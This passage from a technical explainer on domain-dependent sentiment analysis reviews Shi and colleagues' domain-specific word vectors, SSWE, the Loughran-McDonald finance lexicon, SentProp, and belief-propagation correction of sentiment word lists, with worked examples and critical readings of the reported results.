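| Probability of a positive rating | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Probability of "pocket" as a neighbour | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Product | 0.005 | 0.0225 |

The common vector assigns a probability of 0.5 to a positive rating because it also has to fit reviews of novels. The probability that this occurrence is domain-common is 0.005/(0.005 + 0.0225), or 0.18. In step 4, the program gives the occurrence a weight of 0.18 when it adjusts the common vector and 0.82 when it adjusts the electronics vector.

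Suppose "lightweight" has three other occurrences, with probabilities of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.42. Averaging these with the probability for the camera review gives a new overall probability of 0.25. Repeating the calculation for the camera review with 0.25 in place of 0.5 gives 0.07, even before the vectors change. So the loop tends to reinforce an early lead for either vector.

In practice, the program uses negative sampling, with five noise words per neighbour, to avoid summing over the whole vocabulary. It therefore multiplies quantities that are not true probabilities of neighbours, but the logic is the same.

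### The probabilities of four words

Shi and colleagues trained the model on pairs of the four Amazon domains and reported the resulting probabilities for four words. They left some pairs out for "die" and "mysterious".

| Domains | lightweight | die | mysterious | great |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books and DVDs | 0.999 | – | – | 0.760 |
| Books and electronics | 0.404 | 0.435 | 0.297 | 0.603 |
| Books and kitchen | 0.241 | 0.492 | – | 0.628 |
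| DVDs and electronics | 0.380 | – | – | 0.804 |
| DVDs and kitchen | 0.013 | – | – | 0.582 |
| Electronics and kitchen | 0.696 | 0.712 | – | 0.805 |

The estimated probability that "lightweight" keeps its meaning is high for the two pairs of domains where it has the same polarity (books with DVDs, and electronics with kitchen appliances) and low for the rest. "Die" follows the same pattern, since it means breaking down for both toasters and CD changers.

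A cut-off of 0.5 would put all sixteen estimates on the side a reader would expect, though "die" is just below it at 0.492 and "great" is not far above it at 0.582. The size of an estimate is much less informative. "Great" has about the most stable meaning of any opinion word, yet its estimates never exceed 0.805, while the estimate for "lightweight" reaches 0.999 for books and DVDs.

One likely reason is that a word's neighbours change with the domain even when its meaning doesn't. Suppose "book" makes up 4% of the neighbours of "great" in book reviews and none of them in kitchen reviews. With equal amounts of text from both, the common vector for "great" should give "book" a probability of about 2%. Each occurrence of "great book" is then about twice as likely under the book vector as under the common one, and the program counts it as evidence that "great" is domain-specific.

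The rating can't easily outweigh the neighbouring words. In the example above, the rating favours the electronics vector by 1.8 to 1 (0.9 to 0.5), and the neighbour favours it by 2.5 to 1. But a word has only one rating, and it has up to six neighbours with the three-word window that Shi and colleagues use. Six neighbours like "pocket" would favour the electronics vector by about 244 to 1. The rating's weak influence matters most for a word like "unpredictable", whose polarity changes between domains but whose sense doesn't.

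Even a perfectly stable word may not get a high probability. If its two domain vectors match its common vector, the common and domain vectors explain every occurrence equally well, so the probability stays at its starting value. Nothing in the objective favors using one vector instead of three.

Shi and colleagues describe $z_w$ as a property of the word, but their formulas compute a probability for each occurrence and average the results. Suppose a word starts with a 0.5 probability of being common to both domains, then occurs 100 times, and each occurrence favours the domain vector by only 1.1 to 1. If all 100 occurrences had to share one value of $z_w$, the odds that the word is domain-specific would be about 13,800 to 1. Averaging the 100 separate probabilities gives about a 0.48 probability that it is common. The estimate is closer to the share of a word's uses that the common vector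 explains, which is why a frequent word like "great" can end up at 0.6.

Four hand-picked words are weak evidence that the model can sort a whole vocabulary. *Beneath the Tip of the Iceberg* (2020), a survey of sentiment analysis, makes a similar criticism of research on adapting classifiers to new domains. Some papers claim that their models learn how a word's sentiment depends on the domain, but the survey finds "barely any well-defined analysis" to support such claims. A stronger test would ask people which words change polarity between two domains and compare their answers with the model's probabilities.

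### Vectors that learn from sentiment but not from domains

To test whether separating domains helps, Shi and colleagues compared their model with SSWE (sentiment-specific word embedding), which also learns from ratings but has only one vector per word. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2014) introduced SSWE in *Learning Sentiment-Specific Word Embedding for Twitter Sentiment Classification* to separate the vectors of words like "good" and "bad".

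SSWE slides a window of three words along a text. For each window $t$, it makes a corrupted copy $t_r$ by replacing the middle word with a random one. A small neural network gives each window two scores, $f_0$ for how natural the words sound together and $f_1$ for sentiment. Training minimises

$$\alpha\max\big(0,\,1-f_0(t)+f_0(t_r)\big)+(1-\alpha)\max\big(0,\,1-\delta f_1(t)+\delta f_1(t_r)\big)$$

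where $\delta$ is 1 if the text is positive and −1 if it is negative. The first part pushes real windows to sound more natural than corrupted ones. The second pushes them to sound more positive in positive texts and more negative in negative ones. If a window from a positive text has a sentiment score of 0.6 and its corrupted copy has 0.1, the second part contributes a loss of 0.5 before weighting. If the text is negative, it contributes 1.5, and training lowers the window's score.

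Tang and colleagues trained SSWE on ten million tweets, using emoticons instead of human judgements to label them, with smiling faces as positive and frowning ones as negative. They then tested the vectors in a classifier that labelled tweets as positive or negative. With vectors for single words only, the classifier's macro $F_1$ was 83.7 using SSWE and 73.2 using skip-gram vectors trained on the same tweets. SSWE worked best with $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 0.6, and its score fell sharply when $\alpha$ was 1, which removes the sentiment part.

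They also looked at the 100 nearest neighbours of each word in a sentiment lexicon, counting only other words in that lexicon. With skip-gram, 66% of the neighbours had the same polarity as the word, and with SSWE 77%, compared with about 50% for neighbours chosen at random. But when SSWE is trained on camera and novel reviews together, "lightweight" still has only one vector, with one sentiment for both domains.

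### Results on six pairs of domains

For each pair of domains, Shi and colleagues learned vectors from the reviews that other researchers use as unlabelled text, an average of 17,457 per domain. These reviews have star ratings, so they labelled those with more than three stars positive and those with fewer than three negative. They then trained and tested classifiers on the usual split of each domain's labelled reviews, with 400 for testing. They appear to have trained one classifier per domain and averaged the two accuracies.

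Their classifier receives each word as two vectors joined end to end. The common vector is multiplied by $p(z_w=1)$ and the vector for the review's domain by $1-p(z_w=1)$. When the domains are DVDs and kitchen appliances, the domain vector for "lightweight" has a weight of 0.987 and the common vector only 0.013. An unweighted version joins the vectors without multiplying them. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with B for books, D for DVDs, E for electronics and K for kitchen appliances.

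| Method | B, D | B, E | B, K | D, E | D, K | E, K | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 68.0 | 73.8 | 73.4 | 70.5 | 70.6 | 73.9 | 71.7 |
| Skip-gram, separate sets joined | 76.9 | 76.8 | 76.3 | 78.7 | 77.0 | 80.7 | 77.7 |
| Skip-gram, pooled text | 76.9 | 76.5 | 77.5 | 78.3 | 77.9 | 81.9 | 78.2 |
| Yang and colleagues | 76.7 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 79.1 | 76.2 | 80.5 | 77.7 |
| SSWE | 78.3 | 79.1 | 80.1 | 82.5 | 79.5 | 83.5 | 80.5 |
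| Shi and colleagues, unweighted | 77.3 | 78.3 | 77.5 | 79.7 | 78.4 | 80.6 | 78.6 |
| Shi and colleagues, weighted | 79.4 | 80.6 | 79.7 | 84.3 | 82.9 | 85.6 | 82.1 |

The full model did best on every pair except books and kitchen appliances, where SSWE was 0.4 points ahead. Yang and colleagues' method, which ties shared words according to their frequency and doesn't use ratings, did slightly worse on average than skip-gram trained on the pooled reviews, and no better than joining two separately trained sets of vectors. A classifier with labels from both domains can learn to use each set on its own axes, so tying the two sets helps only a little.

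On average, SSWE beat pooled skip-gram by 2.3 points, and the full model beat SSWE by another 1.6. Ratings seem to have helped more than separating the domains did, but this comparison is rough because SSWE also differs from skip-gram in ways other than using ratings, and from the full model in ways other than having a single vector per word. Shi and colleagues didn't test their model without ratings, or with ratings and a single vector per word, so we can't tell how much each part contributed.

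The lead over SSWE averages 1.6 points both for the two similar pairs (books with DVDs, and electronics with kitchen appliances) and for the other four. This doesn't suggest that words like "lightweight" explain the lead. If they did, it should be larger for dissimilar domains, where more words change their meaning. But the lead ranges from −0.4 to 3.4 points among the other four pairs, so noise could hide a modest difference.

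The test sets are small too. With 800 test reviews per pair and accuracy near 82%, the 95% interval around a single accuracy figure is about ±2.7 points. Shi and colleagues report that the full model's lead over SSWE is statistically significant on five of the six pairs, but they don't say whether the significance tests used repeated random splits of the data.

The unweighted version did surprisingly poorly. It uses the same vectors as the full model, learned from the same ratings, yet it was only 0.5 points better than pooled skip-gram on average and worse than SSWE on every pair. Multiplying the vectors by the probabilities added 3.5 points. Shi and colleagues conclude that the probabilities capture which words are sensitive to the domain. The probabilities are clearly useful, but they also change how much each word counts in the average of a review, which might help for reasons unrelated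 to domains. Replacing them with random or frequency-based numbers would have tested this.

### The test on word lists

Shi and colleagues also used the vectors from each pair to predict the polarity of single words. They used two lexicons, Hu and Liu's list of 3,978 opinion words and MPQA. They trained a classifier on 80% of the words and tested it on the rest, repeating this five times. Because the lexicons give each word a single polarity for all domains, they used only the common vectors.

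Averaged over the six pairs, macro $F_1$ on the Hu and Liu list was 0.741 for pooled skip-gram, 0.750 for Yang and colleagues' method, 0.798 for SSWE and 0.799 for the new model. On MPQA, the scores were 0.725, 0.728, 0.774 and 0.780. SSWE and the new model, which both learn from ratings, scored well above the other two and nearly the same as each other. Shi and colleagues expected little benefit from separating domains in this test. Still, the common vectors might have beaten SSWE by more if setting aside domain-specific uses had made their sentiment clearer, since SSWE's vectors mix all uses together.

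The sizes of the lists are uncertain. Shi and colleagues report 1,932 positive and 2,817 negative words for MPQA, but give the total as 3,075 instead of 4,749. Tang and colleagues report the same counts with the correct total, and give 3,075 as the number of words on which both lexicons agree. Tang and colleagues had first removed words that had no vector in their Twitter data. If Shi and colleagues copied these counts, the counts reflect which words occur in tweets and don't show how many occur in other domains, such as kitchen reviews.

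### What the model needs

The model needs ratings from both domains to learn its vectors, and then labelled reviews from both to train the classifiers. As it stands, it therefore can't move a classifier to an unlabelled domain, such as a shop's unrated toaster comments.

A shop that did have the ratings could use them more directly, by training an ordinary classifier on all the rated reviews. Shi and colleagues don't report that comparison. The vectors were trained on roughly ten times as many rated reviews as the final classifiers, so SSWE and the full model may beat skip-gram partly because they used more ratings.

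If each domain has its own classifier, flipped words are also less of a problem in the experiment than they are in transfer. A classifier trained only on book reviews doesn't have to fit the meaning "lightweight" has in other domains. It can learn that the word is a complaint, even if its vector comes from pooled text, as long as that vector is distinctive enough.

Each word also gets the label of its whole review. If the reviewer who denied that a film's actors were "lightweight" gave the DVD a high rating, "lightweight" counts as positive in that review. Shi and colleagues removed very common words before training, and many lists of such words include "not", so the negation may have been missing from the training text. Over thousands of reviews these errors partly cancel out, and "great" will still appear mostly in positive ones.

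Differences in satisfaction between domains affect the estimates. Suppose 90% of book reviews and 75% of kitchen reviews are positive. Reviews containing a neutral word like "bought" would then be positive 90% of the time in one domain and 75% in the other. The word's domain vectors would fit the ratings slightly better than its common vector, even though its meaning is the same in both domains.

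Finally, the model needs a domain label for each review to choose between the domain vectors. For Amazon products the category is known, but a comment on social media may not have one. Shi and colleagues say the model extends easily to more than two domains, with one more vector per word for each. All their experiments use pairs, but the word "lightweight" shows a difficulty with larger sets. It has one meaning in books and DVDs and another in electronics and kitchen appliances. A model of all four domains with a single common vector per word would either wrongly treat the meaning as common to all four or learn it separately in each, without using the agreement within each group.

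### Earlier and later versions of the idea

In *Transfer Learning for Multiple-Domain Sentiment Analysis* (2011), Yoshida, Hirao and colleagues tried to estimate which words have a polarity that depends on the domain. Their method doesn't use word vectors or need ratings in the target domain. Each occurrence of a word has two hidden values, one for whether its polarity depends on the domain and one for whether it is positive, negative or neutral. The program learns how often each word occurs under each combination. With 17 domains there are 54 combinations, three that apply everywhere and three for each domain. The program estimates the hidden values by *Gibbs sampling*, which repeatedly redraws each value at random, with odds that depend on the current guesses for all the others.

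The proportion of positive and negative words then determines the polarity of a review. If it has $N_+$ positive and $N_-$ negative words, its probability of being positive is

$$\frac{N_++1.5}{N_++N_-+3}$$

so a review with six positive words and two negative ones has a probability of 0.68. The program looks only at adjectives and adverbs, and treats a phrase like "not good" as a single word.

Yoshida and colleagues used 10,000 reviews from 17 Amazon domains. They picked three target domains at random, trained the model on one to 14 of the others, and repeated this ten times for each number of training domains. The model always did better than a version of itself that ignored domains.

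The model's word lists were less convincing. "Great", "good" and "excellent" were positive in every domain, and "bad" and "poor" were negative. In kitchen appliances, which had no ratings in this run, the most typical negative words included "durable" and "non-stick", while "frozen" was positive. Electronics did have ratings, but its negative list included "convenient" and "lighter" as well as "defective" and "flimsy". Classification can improve even when many individual words are wrong, because a review contains several sentiment words.

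Later research still distinguishes common words from domain-specific ones, but often uses the sentence to classify a word instead of giving each word a fixed probability. *Topic Driven Adaptive Network for Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (2021) gives the example of "right", which is common to all domains when it means "correct" but domain-specific when it refers to an interest that somebody holds. A single probability could only mark "right" as partly common, while the paper's model uses the topic of a text to separate such meanings.

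*Learning to Share by Masking the Non-shared for Multi-domain Sentiment Classification* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) uses BERT to identify the domain-specific words in each review. In "this is a great helmet", the model should hide "helmet" and keep "great". One part of the model classifies the review with the domain-specific words hidden, and another uses the hidden words to build a domain-specific representation of the review. The final classifier combines the two.

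Without restrictions, the program hid more than 30% of the words, many of them irrelevant. Yuan and colleagues therefore stopped it from hiding common function words or anything in Hu and Liu's sentiment lexicon, which reduced the share to about 15%. This rule treats every opinion word in the lexicon as domain-common, even if its sentiment flips between domains, whereas Shi and colleagues start from opinion words that aren't domain-common.

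The rule about opinion words made almost no difference to accuracy. On reviews from 16 domains, the model averaged 91.47% with it and 91.29% without it, a difference of about 12 reviews out of 6,400. Removing the part that adapts to the domain reduced accuracy to 88.56%, while removing the part that hides domain words reduced it only to 91.0%. The adapted part reads the whole sentence, so it may be able to correct for words whose sentiment flips between domains but which the other part treats as common to all of them, although the experiment didn't test such words separately.

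Yuan and colleagues also ran the transfer test that Shi and colleagues left out. They trained the model on labelled reviews from 15 domains and tested it on the sixteenth, for which it had text but no sentiment labels. Repeating this for every domain gave an average accuracy of 89.84%, 1.6 points below the accuracy with labels from all 16. The best earlier model in the comparison, from *Multi-Domain Sentiment Classification Based on Domain-Aware Embedding and Attention* (2019), reached 87.96%. It also gives words vectors that depend on the domain, but it does not use BERT in this comparison, so part of the difference probably comes from BERT.

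Neither comparison included the vectors of Shi and colleagues, and nor did the 2019 tests on film reviews by Wang and colleagues.

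## Sentiment word lists fitted to one domain: finance, fridges, blenders and films

A *sentiment lexicon* is a list of words, each marked positive or negative. A program can classify a text without any labelled reviews by looking up its words in the list and adding up their marks. The method is crude, but its errors are easy to trace. Anyone can check each entry in a list of several thousand against texts from a domain, whereas Shi and colleagues printed their model's estimates for only four words.

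In their 2020 work on words that change polarity, Wang and colleagues score a sentence $t$ as

$$s=\sum_{w\in t}\text{negation}_w\times\text{intensity}_w\times\text{polarity}_w$$

A listed word typically has a polarity of +1 or −1, and two other factors adjust the score for words such as "not" and "very". Hu and Liu's general-purpose list marks "crush" as negative, so "the machine does crush ice!" gets a negative score. Changing that one entry makes the score positive.

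### "Tax", "vice" and "mine" in company reports

Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, measured how badly a general word list fits one domain. They tested the negative category of the Harvard Psychosociological Dictionary, which finance researchers had borrowed from psychology and sociology. The category has 2,005 words, or 4,187 after they added inflected forms such as "accidents". They applied it to 50,115 annual reports, known as 10-Ks, that 8,341 American companies filed between 1994 and 2008.

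About 73.8% of the matches for this list's negative words in the reports were not negative in a financial sense. The most frequent match was "tax", followed by "costs", "loss", "capital", "cost", "expense" and "expenses". These seven words made up 26% of all matches, and only "loss" is negative in a financial sense. "Board" and "vice" mostly came from mentions of boards of directors and vice-presidents.

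The 73.8% is a share of occurrences, so a few very common words dominate it. Only 25 of the misread words account for almost half of all occurrences. The share of list entries missing from Loughran and McDonald's finance list is nearly the same by coincidence, at 73%, since 1,121 of the 4,187 entries appear on both lists. But an entry can be missing because it is rare in company reports, so the share of entries is a weaker measure of how many are wrong.

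To build their own list, Loughran and McDonald went through every word that occurred in at least 5% of the reports, decided on its most likely use in financial documents, and added inflected forms. More than half of the list's 2,337 negative words, including "felony", "litigation" and "misstatement", are not on the Harvard list, so the Harvard list also misses bad news. Words on the Harvard list make up 3.79% of the average report, and words on the finance list make up 1.39%. If 26.2% of the Harvard hits are truly negative, they account for about 1.0% of the report's words, so the Harvard list misses more than a quarter of the finance list's hits.

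Few of these errors involve a word switching from negative to positive. "Tax" is neutral in a company report, and "vice" and "mine" refer to different things there. The 73.8% is a rate of false alarms and does not measure how many words switch in this way.

Some false alarms are concentrated in particular industries, so they bias comparisons between companies instead of only blurring them. "Mine" made up over a quarter of the negative hits in the 1999 report of Coeur d'Alene Mines, and "cancer" was the tenth most common negative word among drug companies. A researcher who compared companies by their share of negative words would partly be measuring their industry.

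To check the lists against outside data, Loughran and McDonald compared the word counts with each company's stock return over the four days from the filing of its report, minus the market's return. When they sorted the reports into five groups by their proportion of words on the Harvard list, returns showed no pattern. With the finance list, returns fell as the proportion of negative words rose. Across all reports, the correlation with returns was −0.004 for the Harvard list and −0.021 for the finance list. If the reports were independent, the Harvard correlation would be about 0.9 standard errors from zero and the finance correlation about 4.7. But the finance list accounts for only about 0.04% of the variation in returns, so this is a weak test of whether its individual entries are right.

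Loughran and McDonald also found a partial remedy that needs no new list. They weighted each word $i$ in report $j$ by

$$w_{i,j}=\frac{1+\log(tf_{i,j})}{1+\log(a_j)}\,\log\frac{N}{df_i}$$

where $tf_{i,j}$ is the number of times the word occurs in the report, $a_j$ is the average word count in the report, $N$ is the number of reports and $df_i$ is the number of reports that contain the word. A word that occurs in 95% of reports gets a last factor of 0.05, and a word that occurs in 5% gets 3.0. This nearly silences words like "tax", and with these weights the two lists generally gave similar results. But "loss" occurs in more than 90% of reports and nearly disappears too, although it is real bad news. The formula also favours words that are common in one industry and rare elsewhere, which probably includes "mine".

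A finance list also needs updating. The University of Notre Dame's *Loughran-McDonald Master Dictionary w/ Sentiment Word Lists* records the year its editors removed a word from a category. *The Effects of Sentiment Evolution in Financial Texts* finds that the list's negative words have become less negative over time in annual reports. Loughran and McDonald foresaw that managers could avoid words known to hurt the share price, so they made the list long enough to make this difficult.

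### SentProp: a list from twenty seed words

*Inducing Domain-Specific Sentiment Lexicons from Unlabeled Corpora* (Hamilton, Clark and colleagues, 2016) describes SentProp, a program that automates the slow work of reading through a domain's vocabulary by hand. It needs unlabelled text from the domain and about ten positive and ten negative *seed words*. For finance, the seeds include "profit", "gains", "litigation" and "losses". Hamilton and colleagues picked the seeds by hand and, as with pivots, assumed they were reliable.

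SentProp first learns word vectors from the domain's own text. It tabulates the pointwise mutual information of every pair of words that occur within four words of each other, replaces negative values with zero, and compresses the table to 300 numbers per word with a singular value decomposition. It then links each word to its nearest neighbours in a graph. The weight of a link between words $i$ and $j$ is

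$$E_{i,j}=\arccos\big(-\cos(w_i,w_j)\big)$$

which is about 3.14 for vectors that point the same way and 1.57 for vectors at right angles.

The next step spreads sentiment from the seeds through the graph. One can picture a walker who starts at a positive seed and keeps following links, occasionally jumping back to a seed. Words that the walker visits often get a high positive score. The program computes the scores $p$ by repeating

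$$p^{(t+1)}=\beta\,T\,p^{(t)}+(1-\beta)\,s$$

until they stop changing. Here $s$ is 1 divided by the number of seeds for each seed word and 0 for every other word, and $\beta$ sets how far the scores spread. $T$ holds the link weights, each divided by the square roots of the total weights at its two ends. (The paper's printed formula multiplies by those roots, which must be a misprint, since the scores would then grow without limit.) A second run starts from the negative seeds, and a word's final score is

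$$\frac{p^{P}}{p^{P}+p^{N}}$$

where $p^P$ and $p^N$ are its scores from the positive and negative runs. The program then rescales the scores so that their average within the domain is zero.

In an invented graph, four words form a chain: "profit", "dividend", "lawsuit" and "loss". The links have equal weights, $\beta$ is 0.5, and the seeds are "profit" (positive) and "loss" (negative). The positive run gives "dividend" 0.22 and "lawsuit" 0.06, and the negative run swaps these scores. The final score is 0.22/(0.22 + 0.06), or 0.78, for "dividend" and 0.22 for "lawsuit", although neither was a seed.

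The result depends on which seeds the researcher picked. To measure this, SentProp repeats the calculation 50 times, each time with seven randomly chosen seeds from each set, and reports how much each word's score varies. A word whose score varies a lot is a poor candidate for the list.

Hamilton and colleagues tested SentProp by trying to recreate existing word lists, including Loughran and McDonald's. They measured AUC, the percentage chance that the program ranks a random positive word above a random negative one, so guessing scores 50. They mainly compared it with Densifier, which learns a rotation of the word vectors instead of spreading scores over a graph as SentProp does.

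| List to recreate | Text behind the vectors | SentProp | Densifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 20 million words of company reports | 91.6 | 80.2 |
| General English | 20 million words from the 2000s | 83.8 | 77.4 |
| General English | 100 billion words of news | 90.6 | 93.3 |
| Twitter | 1 billion words of tweets | 86.0 | 90.1 |

SentProp did better with small collections of text and Densifier with large ones. Most single domains have little text, so the first two rows are closer to what someone with one product category would face. The advantage also depends on the vectors. On the historical text, replacing SentProp's vectors with skip-gram vectors at their default settings lowered SentProp's scores by more than 40% and Densifier's by more than 10%.

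The finance result doesn't show that SentProp would have avoided the errors in the Harvard list. The AUC test covers only the finance list's positive and negative words, so it leaves out "tax", "costs" and "vice". A second test included neutral words, and SentProp's $F_1$ was 63.1 against 50.3 for Densifier. But the finance list has no neutral words, so Hamilton and colleagues took them from a general English dictionary. They also gave each program the number of words in each category, which someone building a new list wouldn't know.

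### "Soft" in 250 online communities

Hamilton and colleagues' method needs no ratings, so they could build sentiment lists from unrated text. They used all the comments posted in 2014 in the 250 largest communities on Reddit, a discussion site, to score the 5,000 most frequent words in each community, excluding very common function words.

"Soft" was negative in a sports community and positive in r/TwoXChromosomes, which discusses women's perspectives. "Crazy" and "insane" were negative in r/TwoXChromosomes but not in the sports community. "Soft" was negative in sports because it is an insult to a hockey player, according to the project's web page, *SocialSent*.

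Kendall's τ measures how similarly two communities rank their shared opinion words. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Between r/TwoXChromosomes and the sports community it was 0.41, so they ranked about 70% of word pairs in the same order. Between r/TwoXChromosomes and r/TheRedPill, a men's community it often quarrels with, it was 0.58, or about 79%. People who argue about the same subject seem to share more of their opinion vocabulary than people who discuss different subjects.

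These correlations reflect both real differences and errors in the scores. Nobody labelled the Reddit words by hand, and in the tests above SentProp put between 8% and 16% of pairs of positive and negative words in the wrong order. Two communities with identical usage would therefore not reach a τ of 1. Comparing the two pairs of communities is more informative than either correlation alone, because errors probably affect both about equally.

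### Clusters that do not carry over

SentProp assumes that a word's neighbours tend to share its sentiment, although Yu and colleagues found many exceptions in general-purpose vectors. Mudinas, Zhang and Levene (2018), in *Bootstrap Domain-Specific Sentiment Classifiers from Unlabeled Corpora*, looked at where positive and negative words lie in vectors trained on a single domain. They plotted the words in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the vectors vary most.

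In vectors trained on company reports, positive and negative finance words formed two largely separate clusters. Positive and negative words from film reviews did the same in vectors trained on film reviews. But when Mudinas and colleagues plotted the finance words using the film vectors, the two groups were mixed. The researchers concluded that the clusters form within a domain but don't transfer to another.

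They suggest the clusters form because people tend to string similar judgements together. Sentences like "the room is clean and tidy" are more common than ones like "the room is clean but messy". Reviewers also tend to write about things they love or hate, which keeps praise and complaints in separate reviews. The clusters still overlap, since words can be close for other reasons. "Sunny", "stormy" and "hail" are neighbours because they all describe weather.

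Mudinas and colleagues judged the failure to transfer by eye, from two pictures. Groups that overlap in two dimensions may be separable in the film vectors' full 500. The film and finance vectors were also trained by different methods, and many finance words are probably rare in film reviews, so they would get poor vectors whatever their sentiment. Training a classifier to separate the finance words using the film vectors would have been a better test, especially with the reverse experiment.

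Their word lists give firmer evidence. They trained ordinary linear classifiers on the seed words alone, with the same vectors and seeds as Hamilton and colleagues, then used them to label the remaining words. On finance, logistic regression reached an AUC of 94.4 against SentProp's 91.6, and ran more than 70 times faster. It also did better on general English and Twitter. They argue that words in the overlap between clusters cause errors in a method that passes sentiment from neighbour to neighbour, while a linear classifier only fits a boundary between the seeds. The methods disagreed only on borderline words, such as "soft".

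They then built lists from reviews of different product categories and used each list to classify kitchen reviews. They measured performance with micro-averaged $F_1$, which equals accuracy when every review gets one of two labels.

| List | Kitchen reviews |
|---|---|
| Fitted to kitchen reviews | 0.761 |
| Fitted to electronics reviews | 0.749 |
| General-purpose | 0.745 |
| Fitted to video reviews | 0.736 |

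The order fits the idea that word sentiment depends on the domain, with a list from a remote domain doing worse than no fitting at all. But the differences are small. The kitchen list beat the general one by only 1.6 points, and on a five-point rating scale their agreement scores were nearly equal, at 0.236 and 0.235. A fitted list helped more on IMDB film reviews, raising $F_1$ from 0.705 to 0.768.

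A fitted list can also replace labelled reviews. Mudinas and colleagues used theirs to label unrated reviews that contained at least three opinion words, then trained a neural network on these guessed labels. On IMDB, this raised $F_1$ to 0.810. The same network reached 0.821 with about 6,000 real labels and 0.912 with all 25,000. The gap of about ten points between 0.810 and 0.912 is comparable to transfer loss, except that the classifier learned from a word list instead of a source domain.

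### Correcting a general list

Wang and colleagues keep the general list and look for the entries that are wrong in a given domain. They expect such entries to be rare, so most of the words around a wrong entry should have the right polarity. They also assume that people usually join words of similar sentiment with "and" and contrasting ones with "but".

The program collects every word in the domain's text that is on the list, along with other adjectives and adverbs formed from adjectives. It treats "not bad" as a single word with reversed polarity. Each word's starting probability of being positive is 0.70 if the list marks it as positive, 0.30 if negative, and 0.50 if it isn't on the list. The program then links words that occur together in any of five ways.

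| Link | Example | Strength ε |
|---|---|---|
| and | "efficient and quiet" | 0.20 |
| or | "as expected or better" | 0.10 |
| next to each other | "a reasonably quiet fridge" | 0.05 |
| although, though | "too noisy, though it is efficient" | −0.10 |
| but, however | "a powerful but noisy machine" | −0.20 |

The chance that two linked words have the same polarity is 0.5 + ε, which is 0.7 for "and" and 0.3 for "but". Wang and colleagues chose these values using reviews of drills and vacuum cleaners, which they left out of the final test.

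The program combines the evidence by *belief propagation*, in which linked words repeatedly update one another's probabilities. For each link, it calculates a message from word $i$ to word $j$:

$$m_{i\to j}(x_j)\;\propto\;\sum_{x_i}\psi_{ij}(x_i,x_j)\,\psi_i(x_i)\prod_{k\ne j}m_{k\to i}(x_i)$$

The states $x_i$ and $x_j$ are "positive" or "negative", $\psi_i$ is the starting probability of word $i$, and $\psi_{ij}$ is the chance of agreement or disagreement for the link. The product runs over the other words linked to $i$. It leaves out $j$, so that a word doesn't get its own evidence back. Once the messages settle, the probability for each word is proportional to its starting probability times all its incoming messages:

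$$b_i(x_i)\;\propto\;\psi_i(x_i)\prod_{k}m_{k\to i}(x_i)$$

The result is exact if the links form no closed loops and approximate otherwise.

### "Crush", "powerful" and "noisy"

Suppose blender reviews contain "it is powerful and will crush ice" and "noisy, but it does crush ice". The program links "powerful" to "crush" by "and", and "noisy" to "crush" by "but". The general list marks "powerful" as positive and "crush" and "noisy" as negative, so "powerful" starts with a 0.7 probability of being positive, and "crush" and "noisy" each start with 0.3.

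"Powerful" is probably positive, and "and" suggests agreement. Its message that "crush" is positive is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, which leaves 0.42 for negative. "Noisy" is probably negative, and "but" suggests disagreement, so its message is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58 as well. Multiplying everything for "crush" gives

- positive: 0.3 × 0.58 × 0.58 = 0.101
- negative: 0.7 × 0.42 × 0.42 = 0.123

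The probability that "crush" is positive therefore rises from 0.30 to 0.101/(0.101 + 0.123), or 0.45, but the word still counts as negative. A third link of the same strength, such as "quick and will crush anything", would raise the probability to 0.53.

Messages also travel the other way. "Crush" still looks negative, so its link to "powerful" lowers the probability that "powerful" is positive from 0.70 to 0.66. The probability that "noisy" is positive rises from 0.30 to 0.34.

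For each listed word, the program then takes the probability of the polarity opposite to the one on the list. This *polarity change score* is 0.45 for "crush" and 0.34 for the other two words. "Crush" ranks first even though its score is below 0.5. The program outputs only the ranking, so a person still has to decide how far down it to go.

### Finding the wrong words

Wang and colleagues ran the program on sentences from reviews of fridges, blenders and washing machines, and on tweets about films. The collections ranged from 10,000 to 32,000 sentences. Two people who knew the domain judged the top 20 candidates from each method, and a candidate counted as correct only if both agreed that its polarity had changed.

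| Correct among the top 20 | Fridges | Blenders | Washing machines | Films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 12 | 15 | 12 | 15 |
| Inconsistency count | 5 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| SentProp | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The inconsistency count flags a word if it often occurs in sentences whose overall score has the opposite sign to the word's own score. To use SentProp for this task, Wang and colleagues compared its scores with those in the general list and ranked the words whose scores differed most. SentProp wasn't designed to find errors in an existing list, so its poor results on this task don't mean it is a bad way to build a new one.

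The words that changed polarity often described what a machine is for. Fridges keep things "cold and frozen", a blender "breaks down frozen fruit", and a washing machine lets its owner "delay" a cycle. In the film tweets, Wang and colleagues cite "damn, I wanna watch it so bad!", where the negative words express eagerness. Even a list fitted to films has limits, because counting "bad" as praise would get this tweet right but "the acting is bad" wrong.

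Between 60% and 75% of the candidates were correct. This is precision, the share of flagged words that are truly wrong. It doesn't measure recall, the share of truly wrong words that the program found. The judges looked only at words that some method had put in its top 20, so a word that every method missed did not lower any method's score.

### What a gain of 18 points is worth

Wang and colleagues labelled 925 sentences and scored them with different word lists to test how the corrections affect classification. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

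| List | Fridges | Blenders | Washing machines | Films | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General list | 61.2 | 65.4 | 62.1 | 56.7 | 61.4 |
| General list, corrected | 74.6 | 80.8 | 77.0 | 84.9 | 79.3 |
| SentProp's own list | 68.1 | 79.0 | 66.7 | 87.9 | 75.4 |
| Corrected list and SentProp's | 72.4 | 79.0 | 79.9 | 88.9 | 80.0 |

Correcting the list raised average accuracy by 18 points on a sample of 925 sentences. Each sentence contained at least one word that the methods had detected, because the corrections don't affect any others. The gain over all sentences would be about 1.8 points if one sentence in ten contains such a word, and about 0.4 if one in fifty does. Wang and colleagues don't report the proportion. The sample also had a minimum number of sentences for each detected word, so rare words probably count for more than they would in a random sample of affected sentences.

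People also seem to have helped correct the list. Wang and colleagues write that their classification results build on the correctly detected words, meaning those their two judges had confirmed. Someone who applied the program's top 20 without checking would also flip the five to eight wrong candidates per domain and lose some of the gain.

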